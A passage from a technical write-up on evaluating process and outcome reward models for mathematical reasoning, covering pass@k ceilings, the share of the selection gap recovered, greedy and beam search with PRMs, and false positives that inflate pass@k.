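| 1 | 27% | 0.500 | 0.403 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.767 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.900 | 0.810 |
| 4 or more | 13% | 0.96 and up | 0.90 and up |
| Average | | 0.656 | 0.574 |

The estimator is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but it averages out to the true value. As with the best-of-n formula, this is because any k of the n samples are equivalent to a fresh draw of k.

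When n = k, there is only one group, so the formula gives 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise. A test with eight samples per problem needs only this check to compute pass@8.

### Why pass@k is a ceiling and pass@1 a floor

A selector can get a problem right only if the pool contains a correct solution. So its score on each problem is at most the "any correct" score, and the same holds for the averages. This applies to every method that returns a candidate from the pool, including the majority vote. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) states the same bound and calls the difference between pass@k and a selector's score the generation-verification gap.

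In the pencil problem, three of the eight samples are correct, so pass@4 is 1 − 5/70 = 65/70, or 0.93. A reward model that ranked the three correct solutions on top would score exactly this ceiling under the best-of-n formula, because those solutions would have the three largest weights, 10, 20 and 35, which add up to 65. ORM A scored 55/70 because it ranked one correct solution second from the bottom.

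The proof requires the score and pass@k to come from the same pool of candidates, since otherwise the score can exceed the ceiling by chance. It also requires the selector to return one of those candidates. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, points out that a model that repairs a faulty solution can produce an answer that no candidate had. Greedy search also builds new solutions, so the bound does not cover it.

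The baseline is picking a solution at random, which scores pass@1 on average. A reward model can do worse than this if it tends to rank wrong solutions above correct ones. In the test by She and colleagues, Math-Shepherd-7B scored 42.5% on AMC 2023, where pass@1 was 47.8%.

The floor (pass@1) and the ceiling (pass@k) have to come from samples drawn at the same temperature. For one small code model, Chen and colleagues found that pass@1 was highest at a temperature of 0.2 and pass@100 at 0.8. A table that reported each at its best temperature would take the floor and the ceiling from different pools of samples.

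### Failures to generate and failures to choose

The ceiling shows how many of a reward model's failures were avoidable. On average over six benchmarks, R-PRM, the reward model of She and colleagues, chose a correct solution for 49.6% of problems, and pass@8 was 61.4%. So for 11.8% of problems R-PRM chose a wrong solution when a correct one was available, and for the remaining 38.6% none of the eight sampled solutions was correct.

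Whether errors come mostly from the reward model or from a lack of correct candidates depends on the benchmark. On College Math, R-PRM missed a correct solution on 6.5% of problems, while 52.5% had no correct candidate, so the way to get better results there is to improve the policy model or draw more samples. On AMC 2023, R-PRM missed a correct solution on 20% of problems and only 17.5% had no correct candidate, so a better reward model could help considerably.

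Hu recommends measuring this gap before building a verifier, and gives an example where one was hardly worth building. A 35B Qwen model answered each of the 198 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA-Diamond five times, and Hu ran the test three times, which produced 594 pools of five answers. In 87.5% of the pools, all five answers were the same letter. The first answer was correct 47.6% of the time and at least one of the five was correct 50.7% of the time, so a perfect selector could have gained only about 3 percentage points. When Hu had language models choose among the answers, the results got worse.

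GPQA-Diamond may still suit some tests despite the small gap. The gap depends on the policy model and the sampling settings, and not always in the expected direction. With a weaker 9B model, it shrank to 0.67 points because even more of the pools were unanimous.

### The share of the gap recovered

The distance from floor to ceiling is the most that selection can add to a random pick. A reward model's result can then be expressed as a share of this distance:

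share recovered = (score − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1).

A random pick gets 0 on average and a perfect selector gets 1. The table applies this scale to the best-of-8 results of She and colleagues.

| Benchmark | pass@1 | maj@8 | R-PRM | pass@8 | Share, vote | Share, R-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.2 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40% | 40% |
| AMC 2023 | 47.8 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 28% | 42% |
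| MATH | 73.0 | 79.6 | 82.2 | 88.8 | 42% | 58% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 | 58.5 | 44% | 49% |
| College Math | 38.6 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 47.5 | 33% | 27% |
| Minerva Math | 37.2 | 42.7 | 44.1 | 57.7 | 27% | 34% |
| Average | 41.0 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 61.4 | 34% | 42% |

The average gap is 61.4 − 41.0 = 20.4 points. R-PRM recovered 8.6 of these points, or 42%. Majority voting recovered 7.0 points, or 34%, without a reward model.

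The vote is therefore the baseline to beat. It uses the same samples, needs no training and takes almost no compute. All ten PRMs in this test beat pass@1 on average, so comparing them only with a single sample could make every one look successful. But eight scored below the vote, one tied with it and only R-PRM beat it. R-PRM recovered 1.6 of the 13.4 points between the vote and the pass@k ceiling, or 12%.

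The shares in the bottom row of the table are based on the average scores, so benchmarks with large gaps count more. AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 have only 70 problems between them but account for 46% of the total gap. Averaging the six shares instead can change a comparison. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the vote both recover 34% of the gap by the first method, but 39% and 35% by the second. A report should state which method it used.

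### Comparing results from different policy models

A strong policy model raises every score in a table, even that of a random pick. The share recovered corrects for this. Ding and colleagues tested the same PRMs with two policy models on four benchmarks. They reported greedy decoding accuracy rather than pass@1, so the shares below use greedy accuracy as the floor. Greedy accuracy was 66.7% and pass@8 was 75.7% for the Qwen model, compared with 47.1% and 65.0% for the Llama model.

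| Selection | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct: score | Share | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct: score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 68.7 | 22% | 53.2 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 70.1 | 38% | 55.4 | 46% |
| SCAN-Pro | 70.1 | 38% | 57.2 | 56% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored almost 15 points lower with Llama as the policy model, but it recovered more of the available gap, so the low score was due to the policy model.

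The choice of floor greatly affects the ratio. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, use the same ratio, which they call normalized helpfulness, because accuracy varied so much among their datasets and policy models. They tested language models trained as judges on pools of ten responses, one decoded greedily and nine sampled at a temperature of 1. Their floor is the greedy response, which was usually better than the sampled ones, so picking at random gave an average normalized helpfulness of −0.193.

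On this scale, four of the ten judges scored below zero when they chose among whole responses, so a user would have done better to take the greedy response. Yet all ten beat a random pick, so even the worst had some ability to tell good responses from bad. The best judge averaged 0.177. If that average came from a single test, moving the zero point from the greedy response to the random pick, which scored −0.193, would raise it to (0.177 + 0.193) / (1 + 0.193), or 0.31.

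Pass@1 is the better floor for measuring how well a reward model discriminates, but greedy decoding is the better floor for deciding whether to use the model at all. The 38% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in the last table can't be compared with its 34% in the test by She and colleagues, because the two shares are measured from different floors.

### When the share becomes unstable

Dividing by a small gap magnifies small differences. On College Math, the vote recovered 33% of the gap and R-PRM recovered 27%, but their accuracies were 41.5% and 41.0%, a difference of one problem out of the 200 that She and colleagues used from that benchmark.

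The problem is worse on GSM8K. In the Qwen test by Ding and colleagues, greedy decoding scored 95.6% and pass@8 was 98.0%, a gap of 2.4 points. The twelve PRMs scored between 96.4% and 97.1%, a difference of about nine problems out of 1,319, yet the share of the gap they closed ranged from 33% to 63%. On OlympiadBench, where the gap was 19.8 points, the same 0.7-point difference would change the share by less than 4 points.

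The floor and the ceiling are also estimates, and errors in them distort the share more when the gap between them is small. It is safest to print the floor, the vote, the score and the ceiling beside any share, and to omit the share when the gap is only two or three points.

### Gains and losses behind one share

Two selectors can recover similar shares in different ways. Hu compares each choice with the first sample in the pool, which on average scores the same as a random pick. A selector fixes a problem when it replaces a wrong first sample with a correct one, and harms it when it does the reverse. The net gain is the number of problems fixed minus the number harmed.

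In Hu's test on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the same 35B Qwen model wrote five programs for each task. Three runs produced 2,888 pools of five programs. The first program was correct in 2,089 pools, and in another 339 the first was wrong but at least one of the other four was correct.

| Selector | Fixed, out of 339 | Harmed, out of 2,089 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests supplied with the task | 235 | 0 | 69% |
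| Language model of the same family | 199 | 98 | 30% |
| Tests written by a language model | 80 | 2 | 23% |
| Language model of a different family or size | 175 | 118 | 17% |

The language model in the second row found a correct program in 59% of the cases where the first program had failed, but lost about half of that gain by rejecting programs that worked. The machine-written tests found far fewer correct programs but rejected almost none that worked, partly because the selector kept the first program whenever no candidate passed the tests. The two net gains did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Someone who already has a fairly reliable system may well prefer the machine-written tests. The tests supplied with the task did best, but they may overlap with the official tests that decide correctness, so Hu treats their result as an upper bound for test-based selection.

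The same accounting explains the losses on GPQA-Diamond. One language model fixed 5 of the 18 fixable cases and harmed 15 of the 283 that were already right. Its harm rate was only 5.3%, but a net loss of 10 cases against 18 fixable ones made its share of the gap −56%.

### Only mixed pools separate reward models

As the pencil problem showed, reward models can differ only on mixed pools. The share recovered depends only on those pools too.

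Suppose a test has 100 problems, each with a pool of eight candidates. In 40 pools every candidate is correct, in 30 every candidate is wrong, and the other 30 are mixed, with half their candidates correct on average. Pass@1 is 55% and pass@8 is 70%. A reward model that chooses correctly in 21 of the 30 mixed pools scores 61%, so it recovers 6 of the 15 points between pass@1 and pass@8, or 40%. Without the 40 easy problems, pass@1 falls to 25%, pass@8 to 50% and the score to 35%, but the model still recovers 40% of the gap, or 10 of 25 points.

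The share stays the same because pools without a mixture cancel out of it. Let s be the fraction of mixed pools in which the reward model chooses correctly and r the fraction in which a random pick would. Then

share recovered = (s − r) / (1 − r).

The share of the gap recovered also depends on how many candidates in the mixed pools are correct. Suppose a reward model chooses correctly in 70% of mixed pools. If half the candidates in those pools are correct, it recovers 40% of the gap, but if only a fifth are correct, it recovers 62.5%. Two policy models can produce mixed pools of different difficulty, so the share makes their results easier to compare but not fully comparable.

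There may be far fewer mixed pools than problems. On AIME 2024, pass@8 in the test by She and colleagues was 33.3%, so 20 of the 30 problems had no correct candidate, and at most 10 could distinguish one reward model from another.

A published table also gives a lower limit on the fraction of mixed pools, provided that pass@1 is the average over the same k samples. A mixed pool adds at most (k − 1)/k of a problem to the gap, when only one of its candidates is correct. The fraction of mixed pools is therefore at least the gap multiplied by k/(k − 1). For AIME 2024, this is 22.1% × 8/7, or 25.3%, so at least 8 of the 30 problems have mixed pools. For AMC 2023, the same calculation gives between 16 and 33 mixed pools out of 40.

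Each PRM's AIME 2024 score thus depends on eight to ten choices. The ten scores range from 6.7% to 20.0%, or two to six problems solved. A tester who has saved the pools can count the mixed ones exactly and report that number beside the size of the benchmark.

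## Running greedy search with a process reward model

In a best-of-n test, the policy model finishes all its solutions before the reward model scores any of them. In greedy search, a PRM picks the first step from several candidates, then the second, and so on until the solution ends. Its choices therefore determine what the policy model writes next.

### The procedure

A search with n candidates per step works like this:

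1. Give the policy model the problem and the steps kept so far.
2. Sample n continuations, stopping each one at the next step delimiter, usually a blank line.
3. Score each new step with the PRM, which also reads the problem and the kept steps.
4. Add the highest-scoring step to the solution and discard the others.
5. Repeat until a kept step ends the solution or the solution reaches a length limit, then check the final answer as usual.

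In the pencil problem, the policy model puts 0.6 on subtracting 23 and 0.4 on subtracting 46 at the critical point. Eight candidates for that step include at least one correct one 98% of the time. If the PRM scores a correct candidate highest, only easy arithmetic remains. If it scores one that subtracts 23 highest, the search continues from the mistake and will almost certainly end in 37. The PRM has more information in best-of-8 because it also scores the steps after the mistake, including the final answer.

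Unlike best-of-n, greedy search therefore tests whether a PRM's scores on unfinished solutions are good enough to act on. These scores seem less reliable than scores on finished solutions. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured how well Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores predicted whether a solution would turn out correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

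*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared PRM scores on unfinished solutions with the share of sampled continuations that reached the right answer. The scores were often too high, especially with weaker policy models and harder problems. If the PRM overrates all the candidates for a step by the same amount, greedy search still picks the same one, because only their order matters. It would make worse choices if the PRM overrated wrong steps more than right ones.

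### A test with eight candidates per step

Zhang and colleagues ran greedy search with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy model, sampling eight candidates per step at a temperature of 1. They chose this model because its samples vary more than those of the mathematics model they used for best-of-8.

The table gives Zhang's averages over seven benchmarks, and the averages without MMLU STEM, which distorted some of their best-of-8 results as well.

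| Method | All seven | Without MMLU STEM |
|---|---|---|
| One sample (pass@1) | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Majority vote (maj@8) | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| Greedy search, Skywork-PRM-7B | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Greedy search, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (an ORM) | 66.5 | 65.0 |
| Greedy search, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 66.6 | 65.1 |
| pass@8 | 72.8 | 71.3 |

Greedy search with either 7B PRM beat a single sample by about five points, but outside MMLU STEM it did no better than the majority vote. On Minerva Math, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 32.0%, the same as a single sample, while the vote scored 37.1%.

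The 72B PRM clearly beat the vote, but only matched an ORM of the same size that chose among finished solutions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the results were close because greedy search and best-of-8 generate similar amounts of text. It's hard to conclude more, because the comparison changes both the reward model and how it is used. A best-of-8 result for the 72B PRM with the same policy model would have separated the effects of these two changes.

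Zhang and colleagues also give two reasons why greedy search might fall short. The first is that the highest-scoring step may be wrong, and the search can't go back. The second is that their PRMs score whether a step is correct rather than whether the solution will succeed. In the pencil problem, "there are 23 pupils" is correct but makes no progress. A PRM that scores only correctness could still rate it above "23 × 2 = 46", which makes progress but carries a small risk of error. A value model could rate the multiplication step higher because it estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. The researchers therefore expect value models to work better for search.

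### Why pass@8 is not a ceiling for search

Pass@8 limits best-of-8 but not greedy search, which can build a solution that is not among the eight samples. Zhang and colleagues label pass@8 "Upper Bound" in their greedy search results too. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) still measures its results against a "theoretical pass@8 upper bound", although its method removes faulty branches before the policy model extends them.

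Suppose a problem takes five steps, the policy model gets each step right half the time, and any wrong step ruins the solution. A single sample succeeds with probability (1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 3%. Pass@8 is then

1 − (31/32)^8 ≈ 22%.

Now run greedy search with eight candidates per step and a perfect step verifier. It fails only if all eight candidates for some step are wrong, which has probability 1/256 at each step. The search therefore succeeds with probability

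(1 − 1/256)^5 ≈ 98%.

Best-of-8 and this greedy search both generate 40 steps, but best-of-8 needs one sample to get all five steps right, while the search needs only one correct candidate at each step. Pass@k would reach 98% only at k ≈ 125.

A real PRM makes mistakes. If it picks a correct step only 90% of the time when one is available, the success rate drops to (0.9 × 255/256)^5, or 58%. The table shows how fast the success rate falls.

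| How often the verifier picks a correct step when one is available | Success rate of greedy search |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 50% | 3% |

At 50% accuracy, the verifier is no better than a random pick, so the search does no better than a single sample. Pass@1 is therefore still the right baseline for a random choice, even though pass@8 is no longer a ceiling.

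Greedy search helps less when the individual steps are easy. With 20 steps, each right 95% of the time, pass@1 is 36% and pass@8 is 97%. If a PRM raised the chance of a correct choice to 98% per step, greedy search would succeed 67% of the time. An ORM that chose correctly in 80% of the pools that contain a correct solution would reach 78% with best-of-8.

Search has exceeded pass@8 on small benchmarks. On AIME 2024, Cinquin and colleagues measured a pass@8 of 23.3%, or 7 of 30 problems. Greedy search with 20 candidates per step solved 8 problems, and one version of beam search solved 9. A difference of one or two problems could easily be luck, because the searches used fresh samples. Across all 23 datasets, pass@8 averaged 79.8%, and no search method averaged above 71.9%.

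So pass@8 can still serve as a reference point for greedy search, but the distance to it does not measure how much a better PRM could gain. The share of the gap recovered is therefore not a suitable measure for greedy search, as it is for best-of-n. In the five-step example, the perfect verifier would recover (98 − 3)/(22 − 3), or about 500%, of the gap.

### How errors build up, and what backtracking can fix

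*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyzes the same effect in a more general case. It models a PRM's score as the true value of a partial solution plus a limited bias and random noise. A step can fail because no candidate can still lead to the right answer, or because a candidate that can't scores higher than all those that can. The search must avoid both failures at every step, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that at least one can lead to the right answer, but it also adds dead ends that could score highly by chance.

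In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025; ICLR 2026), Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues ask whether a better algorithm can stop such errors from growing. They study sampling rather than greedy search, and aim to produce good answers in the right proportions. For example, valid answers should appear in the same proportions relative to one another as in the policy model's own output. The basic method samples each step with probability proportional to the policy model's probability for that step times the verifier's estimate of the step's value.

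One of their examples uses strings of the letters a, b and c. A string is valid if it contains no c. The policy model picks letters uniformly, so a correct sampler would write a and b equally often. Suppose the verifier always rejects c but overrates every string ending in a by 10%. The sampler then writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. In a string of 100 letters, this adds about 2.4 extra a's, which is hard to notice against a standard deviation of about 5. In a string of 10,000 letters, it adds about 238 against a standard deviation of about 50, so the output is clearly not a fair sample. The error distorts the mix of strings, though every string is still valid. Greedy search would distort the mix far more, because it would choose a whenever a was among the candidates.

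In another example, the verifier's estimates are accurate but arrive one step late, so all candidates for the next step get the same score and the method chooses as if it had no verifier. Greedy search would have the same problem. Best-of-n could still use most of the information, since a late score would count towards the total for the whole solution.

Their algorithm, VGB, handles such errors by sometimes deleting the last step instead of adding a new one. The weight for deleting is the verifier's estimate for the current partial solution. The weight for adding is the average estimate for the possible next steps, weighted by the policy model's probabilities. Suppose the current partial solution has an estimate of 0.8. If the next steps also average 0.8, VGB is equally likely to delete or add a step. If they average only 0.2, it deletes the last step with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or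 80%. VGB therefore tends to delete the last step when the verifier rates a partial solution much higher than its possible next steps.

The main theorem assumes that every estimate is within a fixed factor of the true value and that the algorithm can check finished answers exactly. Under these conditions, VGB can sample finished answers in proportions as close as desired to the correct ones, and the verifier's errors do not accumulate as answers get longer. This accuracy takes more time, which grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps in the basic version and with the square in a modified version.

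A test of a reward model can't meet the second condition, because the reward model has to choose without the answer key. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case, and it requires the estimates to be accurate only on average. VGB then gives most good answers a reasonable chance of appearing, but a user still needs best-of-n or a similar method to pick one.

The experiments mostly used small, artificial tasks. On the task with the letters a, b and c, VGB stayed closer to the right proportions than the basic method, and its advantage grew with length. On a bracket-completion task, none of the other methods tested beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a 0.5B Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 70, against 92 for the basic method, but the two methods differed little in the types of object or the number of distinct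 cases. VGB generally needed more computation. These results support the argument for backtracking, but none of the experiments measured accuracy on mathematics problems, so they don't show how much backtracking would add to a PRM's score on MATH or AIME.

### Keeping several partial solutions

Beam search is a simpler way to protect against a bad choice. It keeps K partial solutions, samples M next steps for each, and keeps the K highest-scoring of the K × M results. Greedy search is the case K = 1. With K = 4, a correct partial solution drops out only if at least four others score higher.

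In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested beam search on almost 6,000 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. At the widest setting, they kept four partial solutions and extended each four ways. When an older PRM, Math-Shepherd, scored the steps, this search beat a single sample by 8.9 points for Mistral-7B, 6.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. When they instead scored steps by how predictable the text was under the policy model that wrote it, Qwen gained nothing, Llama lost 5.4 points and Mistral lost 3.9. They did not compare beam search with best-of-n.

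They also derive that it is safe to compare at most 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²) candidates, where Δ is the difference in true quality between correct and incorrect candidates and σ is the size of the noise in the scores. This limit is about 8 for Δ = 2σ and less than 3 for Δ = σ. But the derivation assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however many there are. If a fixed share is correct and the noise is the same for all candidates, the higher the top score, the more likely it belongs to a correct candidate, so sampling more candidates helps. The losses for Llama and Mistral therefore point to systematic errors, such as a preference for fluent but wrong steps, rather than to noise alone.

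Joo and Klabjan compared beam search with best-of-n using a 1.5B PRM and two small policy models, giving both methods the same number of parallel solutions (16 or 64). On GSM8K and MATH-500, beam search scored lower than best-of-n in five of eight comparisons, with differences ranging from 2.8 points worse to 1.8 points better. They then changed the rule for keeping partial solutions to penalize similar ones, because PRM errors are likely to affect similar solutions in the same way. With this change, beam search beat the ordinary version in seven of the eight comparisons, by up to 4.4 points, and beat best-of-n in all eight.

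The same reward models can perform very differently in the two tests. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports results for both tests on MATH-500 with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy model, which scored 65.8% with a single sample. The best-of-n scores are averages over pools of 8 to 128 samples. Beam search kept four partial solutions and extended each eight ways. RSP, the PRM described earlier, estimates whether a step breaks or repairs the reasoning.

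| Reward model | Best-of-n | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on step labels only | 76.0 | 59.8 |
| Value model trained on final answers only | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 79.9 | 74.0 |
| RSP | 78.3 | 78.6 |

The best-of-n scores are within four points of each other, while the beam search scores differ by almost 19. The PRM trained only on step labels scored ten points above a single sample when it chose among finished solutions, but six points below when it guided beam search. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B ranked first in best-of-n but third in beam search.

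These results support the distinction that Zhang and colleagues drew between judging steps and predicting success. More direct support comes from another experiment in the same paper, in which the RSP architecture was trained on either step labels or final answers alone. The version trained on step labels was slightly better at finding wrong steps on ProcessBench (58.3 against 56.2) but much worse in beam search, where it averaged 59.7% on two benchmarks against 69.5%. The two versions were also trained on different solutions, which may explain part of the difference.

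A PRM trained on step labels can still be useful for search. Greedy search with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored well above a single sample. The model's training labels came partly from Monte Carlo estimation, so they also carried some information about eventual success.

### Comparing greedy search with best-of-n

"Eight candidates" means something different in each method, so the methods' compute use needs checking before their scores. Cinquin and colleagues counted the tokens each method generated across their 23 datasets, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the PRM.

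| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 8 samples | 71.4 | 82 |
| Best-of-8, last step's score | 72.7 | 82 |
| Best-of-8, product of step scores | 72.0 | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6 | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2 | 187 |
| Beam search, 4 kept, 6 candidates each | 71.8 | 202 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 894 |

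Greedy search with six candidates used about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8. At the same number of tokens per candidate, eight candidates would have used about 75 million tokens, close to the 82 million for best-of-8. Increasing the number of candidates from 6 to 20 did not help.

Both versions of greedy search scored significantly below best-of-8 when best-of-8 chose solutions by the last step's score (p = 0.043 and 0.039). This comparison favored best-of-8, because Cinquin and colleagues tried six ways of combining step scores with it and the last step's score did best. When best-of-8 used the product of the step scores instead, greedy search with six candidates was only 0.4 points behind and used less compute.

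Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly completes solutions from different points and uses the PRM's scores on the finished solutions to decide where to search next. One unusually bad result, 31.7% on MMLU STEM, lowers its average. On the other 22 datasets it averaged 73.0%, against 72.6% for best-of-8 with the last step's score, though it generated eleven times as many tokens. This result fits the finding that PRM scores are most reliable at the end of a solution.

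Token counts leave out the verifier's computation. For ten-step solutions, an ordinary PRM reads eight texts in a best-of-8 test, but in greedy search it scores 80 candidate steps, eight in each of ten rounds. The rounds can't run in parallel because the policy model needs the scores from one round before it can generate candidates for the next. Caching can reduce repeated computation on the shared beginning of a solution.

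The results also depend on how the tester splits solutions into steps. If steps are separated by blank lines and the policy model writes its whole solution without one, greedy search has only one step and becomes best-of-n. If the model puts every line of algebra in a separate paragraph, the PRM must make many more choices. A PRM that makes each choice correctly 90% of the time gets five in a row right 59% of the time, but ten in a row only 35% of the time. Two policy models of equal ability can therefore get different results from greedy search because they format their answers differently.

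*Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026) cuts the text into chunks of 10 to 100 tokens instead of splitting it at blank lines. It replaces the PRM with a large general language model and scores each chunk by the probability that model assigns to it. With a pair of Qwen models and about the same number of scoring rounds, this came within 0.3 points of search guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on GSM8K and MATH, and did better by 7.6 points on average on Minerva Math. A good result in guided search therefore doesn't require checking the reasoning, since favoring what a stronger model would write can work as well.

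Greedy search also loses the variety that best-of-n gets from independent attempts. After the first choice, every later candidate builds on the same step, and the search ends with a single answer, so there is no set of answers to vote on. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) found that the candidates for a single step are often near-duplicates, so generating a fixed number at every step wastes computation where they barely differ.

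*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) compares the methods at equal computation, but with a diffusion language model, which fills in a text gradually instead of writing it from left to right. On GSM8K with a budget of eight samples, using an ORM to choose among finished solutions scored 75.1%, while PRM guidance scored 65.2%. With a budget of 32, the difference grew from 10 to almost 13 points. As in Zhang's test, both the reward model and the method differ.

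It also runs the guided method with a single candidate, which is a useful check. With nothing to choose from, the result should match ordinary sampling, and it came close, at 41.6% against 43.1%. In greedy search, a larger difference would suggest that stopping and restarting the policy model at each delimiter had changed its output. After that check, the clearest way to compare best-of-n with greedy search is to use the same PRM, policy model and temperature for both, and to set n so that they generate about the same number of tokens.

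## What the pass@k ceiling hides

Pass@8 is a ceiling on accuracy for best-of-8, but not for greedy search. Even for best-of-8, it can be a poor guide to how much a better reward model would improve accuracy. It counts a problem as solvable if at least one of the eight final answers matches the key, regardless of how the policy model reached that answer or how rarely it does.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

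In the pencil problem, a solution might calculate 23 × 2 = 48 and then 60 − 48 = 14. Both steps are wrong, but the mistakes cancel out and the final answer is correct. Pass@8 for this problem is then 1, even if no other solution in the pool ends in 14. In that case, a PRM that detects both mistakes will give this solution a low score, and the solution selected instead will have a wrong answer.

Real false positives can be odder than this, as several examples in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) show. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered an AIME problem by listing seven steps, under headings, that a solver would take. It carried out none of them, then gave the correct answer, 245. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was asked for the last digit of a tower of powers made of twenty-four 24s. It misread this as a tower of four, but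 its answer was still correct because every such tower with at least two 24s ends in 6.

False positives inflate pass@k more than pass@1, because one is enough for a problem to count as solved. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. On 60 of them, half of the policy model's samples are correct and soundly reasoned. The model can't really solve the other 40, but 2% of its samples on them reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

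| k | pass@k | pass@k counting only sound solutions | Share of solved problems that depend on false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 3% |
| 8 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 9% |
| 32 | 79.0 | 60.0 | 24% |
| 256 | 99.8 | 60.0 | 40% |

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem early, in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, when they tested Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. On MATH, the 62B version scored 27.6% with a single greedy answer and 43.4% with a majority vote over 256 samples, while its pass@256 was 84.5%.

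They read a sample of the greedy answers and estimated that 8% of those marked correct were false positives, rising to 30% at the hardest level. For problems that the vote missed and only one of the 256 samples got right, they estimated that 30% were false positives. They put the corrected pass@256 at more than 68%, which is up to 16.5 points below the original figure but still about 25 points above the vote, so most of the gap between the vote and pass@256 was real.

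### What hand grading does to the gap

Wang and colleagues studied newer models and graded the solutions by hand. They sampled up to 256 solutions per problem from six policy models, three from the Llama 3 family and three from Qwen2.5-Math. They took 90 problems from AIME and 100 each from MATH and Omni-MATH. Graders marked a correct answer as a false positive if the solution skipped essential steps or contained a logical, conceptual or calculation error. They could ignore slips that didn't affect the answer.

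The comparison with pass@N used a 72B ORM to choose among Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct's solutions to the AIME problems. Pass@N was far above best-of-N under automatic checking, but hand grading lowered pass@N more than best-of-N, so the gap shrank. So on some of the problems where the ORM seemed to have overlooked a correct solution, the pool contained no sound solution.

Best-of-n scores also contain false positives, which can change a ranking. Wang and colleagues compared two 1.5B policy models on the 90 AIME problems, using the same ORM to choose among 256 samples. The first model, trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, answered 27 problems correctly (30.0%), but 7 of those answers (25.9%) were false positives. The second answered 25 correctly (27.8%), with 4 false positives (16.0%). Without the false positives, the first model has 20 sound solutions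 and the second has 21. A difference of one problem means little, but the first model no longer leads.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found a much larger effect with more samples. They trained a 4B Qwen3 model with rewards based only on final answers and drew up to 1,024 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning. When only solutions with approved reasoning counted, pass@N levelled off at around 64 samples. At 1,024 samples it was 26.7%, 31.2 points below ordinary pass@N.

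They also trained the same base model with a reward model that scored the reasoning against a rubric for each problem. This raised the stricter pass@1024 to 62.6% and cut the gap to 21.3 points. How much false positives inflate the ceiling therefore depends on the policy model's training as well as on the problems.

Stronger models produce false positives too. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which every correct answer from their 4B model had been a false positive. On these problems, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers were false positives, as were 12 of o4-mini's 25 (both are 2025 models). The problems were picked to provoke this failure, so the rates would probably be lower on an ordinary benchmark.

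Pass@k can still be reasonably defended. The most striking results come from 256 or 1,024 samples, and the invented example above suggests a much smaller effect at k = 8. The same answer checker is used for both the best-of-8 score and pass@8, so pass@8 is still an upper bound. Someone who only needs the number 14 may not care how the policy model found it. The defence is weaker for a PRM, which ought to reject some of the solutions that pass@k counts as correct, although in practice many PRMs accept them.

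### Guessing when there are few possible answers

On a question with four options, a random guess is wrong 75% of the time. Eight independent guesses are all wrong with probability 0.75^8, or 10.0%, so a policy model that guessed at random would have a pass@8 of 90.0% and a pass@1 of 25%.

Zhang and colleagues included MMLU STEM, which has four-option questions, in their best-of-8 test. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy model, the majority vote scored 73.8% and pass@8 was 90.5%. That ceiling is only about half a point above the 90.0% that eight random guesses per question would give.

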